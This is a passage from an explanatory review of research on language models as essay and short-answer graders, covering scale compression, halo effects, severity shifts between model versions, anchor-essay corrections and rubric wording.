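A second human mark solves this problem. Sunkavalli grouped the ASAP essays by the first rater's marks but compared the models with the second rater. Essays that the first rater marked too high are still in the top group, but the second rater's errors on those essays are unrelated and average about zero. An error-free grader would then match the second rater's average in every group.

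All 11 models still compressed the scale on two of the four questions, by a median of 14 per cent of the scale on question 1 and 27 per cent on question 7. The first rater's marks showed the opposite pattern on both, which is what random error should produce in this comparison. Question 2 showed no compression, and on question 8, which asks for a long narrative, the effect was reversed at 8 per cent of the scale. So the models do compress the scale on some tasks, but the 62 and 216 points on the Brazilian essays overstate the effect by an unknown amount.

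*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) found compression in more models. It had 18 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, mark 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a later collection of American school essays. The median model's marks had 0.62 times the spread of the human marks. Human raters agree at 0.745 on this collection, and if that is roughly the reliability of their marks, an error-free grader's marks would have √0.745, or 0.86, times the human spread. Noise in the human marks therefore explains only part of the compression. Some models were harsher than the human raters and others more lenient, with average marks ranging from 0.49 points below the human average to 0.28 above it on a six-point scale. The averages of two DeepSeek models differed by 0.32 points.

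Rangel and Davalos also tested four commercial models on 50 of the essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.75, about the same as human raters, but with so few essays the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

### Halo

To separate a halo effect from real links between the qualities of an essay, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each mark from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. Sunkavalli then measured halo by how strongly the prediction errors on different criteria correlated. If a grader gives an essay higher marks than predicted for grammar, argument and cohesion, a general impression of the essay may be responsible.

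On the Brazilian essays, this correlation averaged 0.26 for the models. Only ASAP had usable human marks, and the correlation there was at most 0.07 for the raters on question 7 and 0.26 for those on question 8. The human average was 0.15. Sunkavalli had decided in advance that the models would need to exceed the human average by 0.10, and they narrowly did.

But in that comparison, models and people marked different essays using different rubrics. Sunkavalli therefore had the models mark the ASAP essays on the same criteria as the human raters and analysed all the marks together, which reversed the result.

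| | Median model | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP question 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP question 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The two human raters' halo on question 7 rose from almost nothing to 0.36 and 0.47 when the models' marks were added to the analysis, even though the human marks had not changed. This is likely because the 11 models outnumbered the two human raters, so the estimate of each essay's quality depended mostly on the models' marks. If a human rater thought an essay was better than the models' marks suggested, all of that rater's marks for it would be higher than predicted, which this measure treats as halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that the second analysis might not have happened if the first had shown no excess halo in the models.

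The evidence that separate requests reduce halo is clearer. Six of the cheaper models marked 125 Brazilian essays again, with one request for each criterion. Halo fell for five of the six models, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This supports asking about each criterion separately as a precaution, though it doesn't show that the separate marks are more accurate.

### Version changes

Companies replace their models every few months, and a school may not notice that a different version is now marking its essays. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

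| Older and newer model | Change in average mark | Change in QWK (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five changes in average mark were larger than chance would explain. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see its results drop by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, even if its pupils wrote just as well. The two Sonnet updates show that a new version of a model can be harsher or more lenient than the last. QWK also changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that it would stay the same while severity changed, so that schools watching only QWK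 would miss the change.

All the models ran on Amazon's hosting service, so changes to its software could have contributed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, removed most of this doubt by using fixed copies of open-weight models, though these scored machine-learning research proposals rather than essays. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of proposals that Zhang and Yang had partly constructed for the test, but the difference on a broader sample was smaller and could be due to chance.

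The third update, to Mistral Small 3.2, did more damage because the model gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed. It was also more lenient on average than the previous version, but correcting for this would not have helped because the scores no longer separated good proposals from bad ones.

Recent commercial models change just as much between versions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had them review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6's on 183 papers, and a newer Gemini model's was 53 points lower than an older one's on 60 papers. In a separate comparison of 57 papers, the two Opus versions ranked the papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but differed on how good a paper had to be to be accepted. Even when told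 that the conference accepts about 30 per cent of papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 92 per cent and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 per cent.

### Why repeated marking is not enough

Having a model mark each essay several times and averaging the scores reduces the random variation between runs, but not severity or stable disagreements about particular essays, which are the same in every run. On the Brazilian essays, the random variation had a standard deviation of 43 points, which averaging three runs reduces to 43 ÷ √3, or 25. Together, the three sources of error have a standard deviation of 98 points for one run, 92 for the average of three and 88 for the average of an unlimited number.

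Random variation between runs was small. Nine of the twelve models met Sunkavalli's standard for consistency with a single run, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, the cheaper models gave nearly the same marks every time, but this hardly changed their severity.

Consistent marks were often still inaccurate. Sunkavalli compared the models' average marks over three runs with the human marks on ASAP, using the typical gap between the two human raters as a benchmark. The best model's error was smaller than this gap on question 8 (2.63 points against 2.74) but larger on the other three questions. On question 7 its error was 3.54 points, almost twice the human gap of 1.88.

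### Anchor essays

A school can correct a model's severity with anchor essays, a small set that people have already marked. The simplest correction adds a constant to all its marks, as with the UK assignments. Sunkavalli tried this on the Brazilian essays, using some as anchors and measuring the error on others.

| Correction | Average RMSE, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Constant, from 10 anchors | 167 |
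| Constant, from 30 anchors | 162 |
| Constant, from 100 anchors | 160 |
| Straight line, from 100 anchors | 154 |

Ten anchors achieve most of the possible improvement. If the errors left after the best constant correction have a standard deviation of σ, estimating that constant from n anchors has a standard error of σ ÷ √n, so the expected RMSE is about σ√(1 + 1/n). With σ at 159.5, this gives 167 for 10 anchors, 162 for 30 and 160 for 100, which match the figures Sunkavalli found.

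A straight-line correction also adjusts the spread of the marks, but it cannot improve their correlation with the human marks. The human marks have a standard deviation of about 180 points and the models' average correlation is about 0.52, so the lowest RMSE such a correction can reach is about 180 × √(1 − 0.52²), or 154. Giving every essay the average human mark would produce an RMSE of about 180, which is lower than that of the uncorrected models. Some of the remaining error comes from the website's markers rather than the models.

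The correction matters most around a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays, judging by the website's marks. A constant correction based on 100 anchors reduced this to 10 per cent, but Nova Lite then wrongly passed 16 per cent. About a quarter of the results were still wrong, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make pass or fail decisions alone.

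Attempts to undo compression with anchors can backfire, as they did with the UK assignments. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-marked essays to set where each level of the six-point scale began for their best model. The model then gave a 5 or 6 to 53 per cent of the essays that people had scored that high, up from 9 per cent. But the share of essays at least two points away from the human mark rose from 7 to 20 per cent, and QWK fell from 0.58 to 0.54. Averaging the best three models before setting the levels raised QWK to 0.62. QWK reached 0.72 with 25 human-marked essays and 0.76 with 100, but only when they added each essay's length to the calculation, which can reward pupils for writing more.

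### Monitoring for version changes

A school can also use anchor essays to detect that a model has changed. It has the old and new versions mark the same essays, then tests whether the average difference in marks is larger than chance would produce. Using the same essays cancels out differences in their quality, and the test needs no human marks.

With 20 essays, Sunkavalli's monitor had at least an 86 per cent chance of detecting each of the four larger version changes. It needed about 100 essays to reliably detect the 19-point change between the two Opus versions. The difference between two versions' marks varied from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 11 to 23 points for the average difference across 20 essays, which is small enough to detect a 133-point change easily but too large to detect a 19-point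 change reliably.

A school should store the old version's marks while that version is still available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had marked the Brazilian essays but before it could mark the American ones. If the monitor detects a change, the school can use human-marked anchors to calculate a new correction. With 100 anchors, the new correction fixed the false 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to within about 13 points in 95 per cent of trials.

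A monitor that checks only the average would miss an update that changed the order of the essays but not their average score. Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 requests. It looks first for scores bunched on one value, then for changes in the order that exceed the old version's random variation, and finally for a change in the average. They recommend not using the new version if the scores have bunched, scoring the work again if the order has changed, and making a simple correction if only the average has changed. The anchors also need to resemble the work that the model will mark, since the partly constructed set made Gemma 4 look stricter than it was on ordinary proposals.

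## Changing the wording of the rubric

Rewriting the prompt can change a grader's marks even when a school keeps the same version of the model. At the three UK universities, for example, adding the full rubric helped none of the models and made one much less accurate. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested two versions of the rubric on nearly 40,000 essays.

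### Criterion names or the full rubric

The essays came from three public collections. ASAP 2.0 supplied 24,728 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall mark from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE supplied 6,482 essays by learners of English, with marks from 1 to 5 on six criteria: cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions (such as punctuation). The third, DREsS, has marks from 1 to 5 for content, organisation and language. It combines 1,979 essays by undergraduates learning English with 6,508 from older collections, whose marks were converted to the same criteria.

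Kucia and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. None of the models received marked examples. For ELLIPSE and DREsS, the short prompt gave only the names of the criteria and a scale from "1.0 (Poor) to 5.0 (Excellent)". The long prompt contained the full rubric, which describes each level. For example, the description of a 5 for syntax begins "Flexible and effective use". The full rubric for ASAP 2.0 requires "clear and consistent mastery" for the top level and mentions "severe flaws" in the bottom one.

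The table gives the QWK between each model and the human marks, averaged over the criteria.

| Model | ASAP 2.0, short | ASAP 2.0, full | ELLIPSE, short | ELLIPSE, full | DREsS, short | DREsS, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
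| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The full rubric was better for all five models on ASAP 2.0, and the short prompt was better for all five on DREsS, though only by 0.02 to 0.05. On ELLIPSE, the full rubric was better for two models, the short prompt was better for two, and the fifth showed no difference. Kucia and colleagues conclude that a full rubric helps with holistic scoring, while criterion names alone generally work better when a model marks several criteria.

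That rule is based on only one holistic collection, ASAP 2.0, and its short prompt asked for a holistic mark from 1 to 6 without naming any criteria. The models therefore got criteria for ASAP 2.0 essays only from the full rubric, whereas the short prompts for ELLIPSE and DREsS already included them.

The lower agreement on separate criteria is hard to attribute to the models alone, because human raters also agree with each other much less on ELLIPSE than on ASAP 2.0.

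### Severity changed, but the ranking hardly did

Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions give a model too many constraints at once and make its judgements less consistent. If so, the full rubric should have made the model worse at telling strong essays from weak ones. They do not report correlations between the model's marks and the human ones, but QWK, the two standard deviations and the difference in averages are enough to estimate them. For Llama 70B on ASAP 2.0 with the short prompt, the estimate is 0.533 × (1.01² + 0.72² + 0.39²) ÷ (2 × 1.01 × 0.72), or 0.62. The last two columns of this table show the results of the same calculation for every criterion. They are approximate because the published figures are averages over two parts of each collection.

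| Criterion | Average difference from human marks, short | Full | QWK, short | Full | Estimated correlation, short | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0: overall | −0.39 | −0.05 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ELLIPSE: cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| ELLIPSE: syntax | −0.48 | −0.73 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| ELLIPSE: vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
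| ELLIPSE: phraseology | −0.74 | −1.07 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| ELLIPSE: conventions | −1.05 | −1.03 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ELLIPSE: grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DREsS: language | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DREsS: organisation | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DREsS: content | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Except on syntax, the estimated correlations are nearly the same with both prompts. The full rubric mainly changed how severe Llama 70B was and how much of the scale it used. On ASAP 2.0, the full rubric removed most of the model's severity and widened the spread of its marks from 0.72 to 0.91, close to the 1.01 for human marks. On cohesion, it made the model almost half a point harsher. The constraints explanation therefore fits these results poorly, at least for this model.

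The full rubric also seems to have changed the format of the marks. On ASAP 2.0, exact agreement rose from 17 per cent with the short prompt to 47 per cent with the full rubric. If all marks under the short prompt had been whole numbers, every mismatch would have been at least one point, and the average error would have been at least 0.83. The published error is 0.73, so Llama 70B must have given some fractional marks, although the prompt asked for whole ones.

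The models marked grammar and conventions most harshly, about a point below the human marks on a five-point scale. QWK for these criteria is very low, but their estimated correlations are similar to those for other criteria, so the main problem is severity. Adding a constant to Llama 70B's grammar marks would raise QWK from 0.20 to about 0.49. A grader with as much random error as one human rater would average about 0.58 on this collection. Kucia and colleagues note that their prompts did not mention the writers' age or language background, which may have led the models to apply a native speaker's standard, but they did not test this.

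Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, also found a case where a more detailed rubric changed how severely a model graded. Three of the four models did about as well with a 78-word rubric as with the original 375-word one, but worse with none. Gemini 1.5 Flash became more lenient as the rubric grew longer, and its agreement with the human marks fell.

### How many essays reveal a bias

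Kucia and colleagues calculated how many human-marked essays a school would need to detect that a model is too harsh or too lenient. They started with five essays and subtracted the human mark from the model's mark on each. They then drew five of these differences at random, with repeats allowed, and took their average. Repeating this 10,000 times gave a 95 per cent confidence interval for the bias. If the interval included zero, they added five more essays and recalculated it, stopping once it excluded zero.

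On ELLIPSE, five essays were enough to detect bias in at least 90 per cent of the combinations of model, prompt, criterion and part of the collection. On ASAP 2.0, the median was 10 essays, but one combination needed 1,460. On DREsS, two of the 60 combinations showed no detectable bias even with every available essay.

The range arises because the number of essays needed is about (1.96 × e ÷ b)², where b is the bias and e is the standard deviation of the differences. For Llama 70B on ASAP 2.0, the short prompt has a bias of 0.39 and an e of about 0.80, so the formula gives 16 essays, while Kucia and colleagues found 20. With the full rubric, the bias is only 0.05 and e is about 0.86, so the formula gives roughly 1,100, while they found 515 for one part of the collection and 1,460 for the other.

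The smallest of these sample sizes are too low. Even if a grader has no bias and is equally likely to mark an essay too high or too low, the differences on five essays will all have the same sign one time in 16, and the interval will then exclude zero. Testing again after every five essays increases the chance of finding a bias that doesn't exist.

Detecting a bias also takes far fewer essays than correcting it. Five essays would reveal that Llama 70B is harsh on grammar, but estimating the size of the error to within a tenth of a point would take about 150.

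### Mixtral's own rules for marking science answers

A model may need more guidance to mark a science answer than to mark an essay. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) had Mixtral mark middle-school pupils' answers to 12 questions, mostly on physics. For one question, pupils had to explain how heating water changes its temperature and the movement of its molecules. The researchers tested the model on 100 answers to each question, divided evenly among two or three levels such as "Beginning" and "Proficient".

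Mixtral marked the answers without a rubric, with the human-written analytic rubric, and with rubrics it had written itself. To help Mixtral write its own, the researchers showed it human-written rubrics for either one or all 11 of the other questions. In some versions they also supplied the holistic rubric for the question, or up to five answers with human marks.

The researchers then used software to compare the meaning of Mixtral's rules with that of the human-written ones. The table shows how well they matched as an F1 score, which combines the share of Mixtral's rules that matched a human one with the share of human rules that Mixtral covered. A complete match has an F1 of 1.

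| Rubric used for marking | Match with human-written rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8% |
| Human-written | 1.00 | 50.4% |
| Mixtral's, after 1 example rubric | 0.58 | 49.2% |
| Mixtral's, after 11 example rubrics | 0.66 | 49.4% |
| Mixtral's, after 11 example rubrics and the holistic rubric | 0.75 | 54.6% |
| Mixtral's, after 11 example rubrics and marked answers | 0.35 | 48.4% |

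Without a rubric, Mixtral did no better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time on questions with three levels and half the time on those with two. Each of the rubrics raised its accuracy to around 50 per cent, which is still poor. Mixtral's best rubrics beat the human-written ones by four points, but that difference could be due to chance because accuracy varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 9 to 12 points.

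When given the marked answers, Mixtral unexpectedly tended to write rules that only listed what a good answer mentions, such as "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating". A pupil could satisfy that rule without explaining that heating makes the molecules move faster. In a University of Georgia announcement of the study, Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, describes a similar error in marking, where a pupil mentions that the temperature rises and the model treats this as evidence that the pupil also knows the particles speed up.

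Wu and colleagues conclude that rubrics closer to the human-written ones make marking more accurate. In their results, however, accuracy depended little on this similarity once the model had some rubric. Rules written after seeing marked answers matched the human ones least but were only two points less accurate. Pupils who mention the right keywords usually understand the process, as the researchers point out, so a keyword rule can give the right mark for the wrong reason. The rule would stop working if pupils learned to write the keywords without the explanation.

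The match scores also sometimes understate how closely Mixtral's rules agree with the human ones. One Mixtral rule said that air molecules in a ball move more slowly in the cold, while the human rule said that they move faster in the heat. The software counted this as a mismatch, although the physics is the same.

### Testing the criteria inside a model

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model applies the rubric's criteria or forms a general impression that happens to produce a fitting mark. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for the criteria in models' activations, the numbers a model computes in each layer as it processes a text. They studied 25 small open-weight models, with up to 10 billion parameters, using 75 answers from BESTEP, an English test for Taiwanese college students.

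The researchers began with 26 highly rated answers and had a larger model rewrite them, making each new version worse on one criterion, such as grammar, while keeping everything else the same. This produced 104 weakened answers. Two trained graders compared each with its original and correctly identified the weakened criterion every time.

Next, they recorded the activations just before a model wrote its mark. For each criterion, they subtracted the average activations for the weakened answers from the average for the originals to get a direction. Moving a model's activations along the grammar direction should make an answer look more like one with good grammar.

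They then had each model reread a weakened answer while they added one of these directions to the activations in a single layer. They measured the effect on the expected mark, which is the average of the possible marks weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. A model that gives a 3 and a 4 equal probability, for instance, has an expected mark of 3.5. The researchers compared how much the expected mark changed when the direction matched the weakened criterion with how much it changed when the direction belonged to another criterion. They reasoned that if the model handled the criteria separately, adding the grammar direction should raise the expected mark of an answer with bad grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction would.

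Huang and colleagues found that it made almost no difference which direction they added. Five of the six directions raised the expected mark, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average, while the direction for the relevance of the argument had no detectable effect. The matching direction raised the mark by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or 1.7 per cent of the matching direction's effect. This advantage rose to 8 per cent when they used only the most reliably measured quarter of the directions.

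On the two longer writing tasks, the directions for different criteria were partly distinct, so the models represented some differences between the criteria. But when the researchers removed the component shared by all the directions, what remained changed the mark no more than a random direction did. Most of the effect therefore came from something like a general representation of quality.

This is weaker evidence against separate criteria than it may appear, because the models gave only one overall mark. If a marker judged grammar and vocabulary separately and added the results, improving the vocabulary of an essay with bad grammar would raise the total just as much as improving its grammar. A more direct test would be to ask the models for a separate grammar mark and check whether the grammar direction changed it more than the vocabulary direction did.

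The experiment also used a single grading prompt, so it cannot show what happens when the rubric changes. All 25 models were base models, without the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions, and their marks agreed only modestly with human marks (a median correlation of 0.41). The seven models with correlations of at least 0.6 gave the same result. Huang and colleagues had no human marks for the separate criteria, so they could not tell whether the shared direction is a fault of the models or reflects a halo effect in human marking.

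Experiments with different prompts give more direct evidence of how a rubric's text affects marking. Mixtral needed some rubric to mark science answers better than chance, so the text affected its judgement there. When Llama 70B marked essays, most of the text beyond the names of the criteria affected only how severe the marks were and how widely they were spread. The model's ranking of the essays seems to have depended mainly on what it had already learned about writing.

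### Three causes of prompt sensitivity

A new prompt can change marks because the model applies different criteria, uses the scale differently, or reacts to wording that should not matter. Comparing how the essays rank under each prompt helps to separate these causes, because a change in severity or spread leaves the ranking mostly intact, while a change in criteria usually alters it.

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used Kendall's τ to measure agreement on 13 sets of criterion marks for ASAP essays. Adding background information and three marked examples to separate prompts improved GPT-4o's ranking on all 13 sets, but improved Llama 3.1 70B's on only two and worsened it on three. Kendall's τ depends only on order, so a change in severity cannot explain these results. The examples probably helped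 GPT-4o match what the human raters valued, though they may also have led it to copy superficial features, as Mixtral did.

A model can also revise the criteria itself. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) had models mark sample essays, compare their marks with the human ones and rewrite the rubric. They kept a new version only if it improved agreement on a separate set of 100 essays. In one comparison on ASAP, revising a one-sentence rubric raised QWK from 0.17 to 0.48, compared with 0.26 for the original human-written rubric. The revised rubrics contained rules that tied particular features to particular marks. The gain in QWK could have come from better criteria, better use of the scale or both, and a teacher would still need to check that the new rules give credit for the right things.

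If new wording changes only how the model uses the scale, a school can correct the marks with anchor essays that people have already marked. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) made this kind of correction with GPT-4o-mini on ASAP 2.0 in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. Using 100 human-marked essays to adjust the model's marks to the human scale raised agreement (QWK) from 0.46 to 0.54. Their full method reached 0.70, also with 100 human-marked essays. It turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, requires evidence from the essay for each item, and learns from the human marks how to combine the results. The further gain must come from better information about the essays, since the simpler method had already adjusted the scale.

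Replacing words in a rubric with synonyms, changing its layout or listing its levels in a different order should not affect the marks. However, when eleven models marked essays with a paraphrased rubric, some changed places in the order from lenient to severe. Xu and colleagues compare marking with a rubric to answering a multiple-choice question whose options are the levels. They found that six models favoured levels in certain positions on the list, whatever marks those positions stood for. Their test puts each level in each position equally often, so averaging marks over these versions should cancel much of the preference. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a similar test, with the levels in ascending, descending or random order, and also varies the symbols that stand for the marks.

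Researchers disagree about which changes to a rubric are trivial. Hong and colleagues treat a rubric with its criteria in reverse order as equivalent to the original. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) counts only typing errors, line breaks and synonyms as trivial, and treats a reordered rubric as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. To a teacher, the reordered rubric describes the same standard, so a student should not get a different mark because of it. But the order of the criteria affects the models' marks, so a school that rearranges its rubric should check the marks again.

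## Short science answers and mathematical proofs marked for partial credit

A short science question usually comes with a reference answer, and the marker decides whether a pupil's answer means the same thing. Essay questions rarely have one, because two excellent essays can have little in common. The marker can easily accept an answer that restates the reference or reject one about something else. It is harder to decide how much credit to give an answer that contains half of the explanation or adds a false idea to a true one. Mathematical proofs are longer but raise the same problem, because a proof can be sound in outline and still have a gap.

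### Two categories or five

Researchers often test short-answer graders on SciEntsBank, a collection of nearly 11,000 answers to 197 science questions. Experts put each answer in one of five categories: correct, partially correct but incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, or outside the subject. A simpler version uses only correct and incorrect, and counts partially correct answers as incorrect.

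In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B mark these answers. The prompt contained the question, the reference answer, the student's answer and a list of the categories. Despite the paper's title, the published prompts name the categories without defining them, so the model had to infer what "partially correct incomplete" covers.

Qwen chose the experts' category for 76 per cent of answers when there were two categories and 57 per cent when there were five. With three categories (correct, contradictory and incorrect), agreement was in between. More categories offer more ways to disagree, so Deng and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as QWK does but counts every disagreement equally:

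kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Qwen's kappa fell from 0.51 with two categories to 0.34 with five. These figures imply that chance would produce about 51 per cent agreement with two categories and 35 per cent with five. Qwen's agreement therefore exceeded chance by 25 of a possible 49 percentage points with two categories, but by only 22 of a possible 65 with five.

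A sample answer in the prompts helps to explain the drop. The question asks what mitochondria do, and the reference answer is that they generate most of the cell's ATP, a source of chemical energy. The student writes that "the mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell". Suppose a teacher labels this partially correct, because it mentions power but not ATP, while a model labels it irrelevant, because it repeats a slogan without describing a function. These labels disagree under the five-category scheme but agree under the two-category scheme, where both count as incorrect. If Qwen separated correct from incorrect answers in the same way under both schemes, about 19 in every 100 answers were cases of this kind.

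Another teacher might accept "powerhouse" and mark the answer correct, and the two teachers would then disagree even with only two categories. Qwen's most common errors were marking partially correct answers as correct and correct answers as partially correct. It also often gave partial credit to irrelevant answers, and it was more lenient than the experts overall.

Three other models also had trouble separating correct answers from partially correct ones. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen score 996 SciEntsBank answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities, such as whether an answer contains the right concepts and connects them correctly. Correct answers averaged 3.08, partially correct ones 2.48 and contradictory ones 1.27. When Zhao and Li counted an average of 3 or more as correct,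 kappa was between 0.49 and 0.59, although each model's scores hardly changed over three runs.

Deng and colleagues also altered some answers automatically to see whether the marks would change. Paraphrasing made little difference, typing errors lowered agreement somewhat, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it most. But some of the replacements changed the meaning, so the test overstates how much harmless rewording affects the marks. For example, one turned "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off", which Qwen rightly marked incorrect. Qwen also rejected more than 90 per cent of texts that contained no real answer, including some written to persuade it to give a good mark.

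### A comparison with serving teachers

SciEntsBank has only one official label for each answer, so these studies cannot show how often two teachers would agree. Henkel, Boxer and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* with 38 serving teachers from Carousel, a British quizzing platform. The teachers marked 1,710 answers to 12 science and history questions for pupils aged 5 to 16. Two teachers marked each answer correct or incorrect, and a third decided when they disagreed. The researchers had removed blank answers and exact copies of the reference answer, so every remaining answer needed some judgement.

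The first two teachers agreed on 87 per cent of answers, with a kappa of 0.75. After seeing a few marked examples, GPT-4 matched the final decision on 85 per cent, with a kappa of 0.70. Without examples, its kappa was 0.68. GPT-3.5 had a kappa of only about 0.45 because it rejected half of the correct answers.

Henkel and colleagues describe GPT-4 as close to human performance, but their comparison favours GPT-4, because a decision by up to three teachers is more reliable than one teacher's mark. A fairer comparison would be with how often a fourth teacher would match that decision, which depends on why teachers disagree. If some answers are so ambiguous that teachers split evenly on them, a fourth teacher would match the decision 87 per cent of the time. If teachers instead make occasional independent slips, each must be right about 93 per cent of the time for two teachers to agree on 87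 per cent of answers, and a fourth would match the decision on about 92 per cent. GPT-4 therefore matched the decision between two and seven percentage points less often than a fourth teacher would. The gap may be nearer two points, because the teachers mostly disagreed about answers that were partly right.

### Partly right answers

Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) examined partly right answers more closely in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*. In their study, 152 Israeli high-school students wrote two explanations in Hebrew, one of why smoking makes exercise harder and one of why anaemia does. A biology education expert marked each explanation against ten yes-or-no criteria. A second expert and several models then marked the same explanations. The language models judged each criterion in a separate prompt with ten marked examples, and the researchers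 took the majority verdict of three runs. They also trained a much smaller language model on the marked answers of 669 other students.

The table gives the average number of criteria, out of ten, on which each marker disagreed with the first expert.

| Question | Criteria met | Second expert | Small trained model | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
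| Smoking | 5 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 2.70 | 1.30 |
| Smoking | 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Anaemia | 0 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 5.57 |
| Anaemia | 5 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| Anaemia | 10 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0.00 | 2.18 |

GPT-5.2 made few errors on very good and very bad answers but many on those in the middle. Fixed rates of wrongly rejecting satisfied criteria and wrongly accepting unsatisfied ones could not produce this pattern, because the average number of errors would then change linearly with the number of criteria an answer satisfied. On the smoking question, a linear relationship would give about 0.6 errors for answers that satisfied five criteria, but GPT-5.2 averaged 2.70. This may be because students with partial knowledge express each point less clearly, or because of a halo effect.

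The second expert didn't have this difficulty in the middle. However, the first expert had written the rubric, and the two had practised applying it together a few years earlier. A teacher who had only read the rubric would probably agree less with the first expert.

Claude's results show that a model's performance on one question can be a poor guide to its performance on another. Claude was the best of the large language models on the smoking question and by far the worst on the anaemia question, although both used the same ten criteria. On average, it credited anaemia answers that met none of the criteria with meeting more than five. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues took their prompts from earlier work with GPT-4o, and these prompts may not have suited Claude, but that does not explain why the same style of prompt worked on the smoking question.

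To find out which answers are hard to grade, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, turned to item response theory, a statistical method normally used to analyse exams. An exam analysis estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question. Here, 17 open-weight models were the candidates and the students' answers were the questions. A model "passed" an answer if it chose the same one of the five categories as the experts. The probability of this is

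P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b + u))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of grading the answer, and u allows a model to be better or worse on a particular science question. Leaving u aside, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the right category, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73 per cent chance.

On the hardest fifth of the SciEntsBank answers, Gemma-3-12B was right 16.6 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1 per cent. Accuracy on these answers is low partly by definition, because the method calls an answer hard when many models get it wrong. But when Cong and colleagues estimated difficulty separately from two random halves of the models, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.79. Different models therefore tend to fail on the same answers, as they did on the UK assignments. Here too, mistakes in the human marks could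 explain some of the shared failures.

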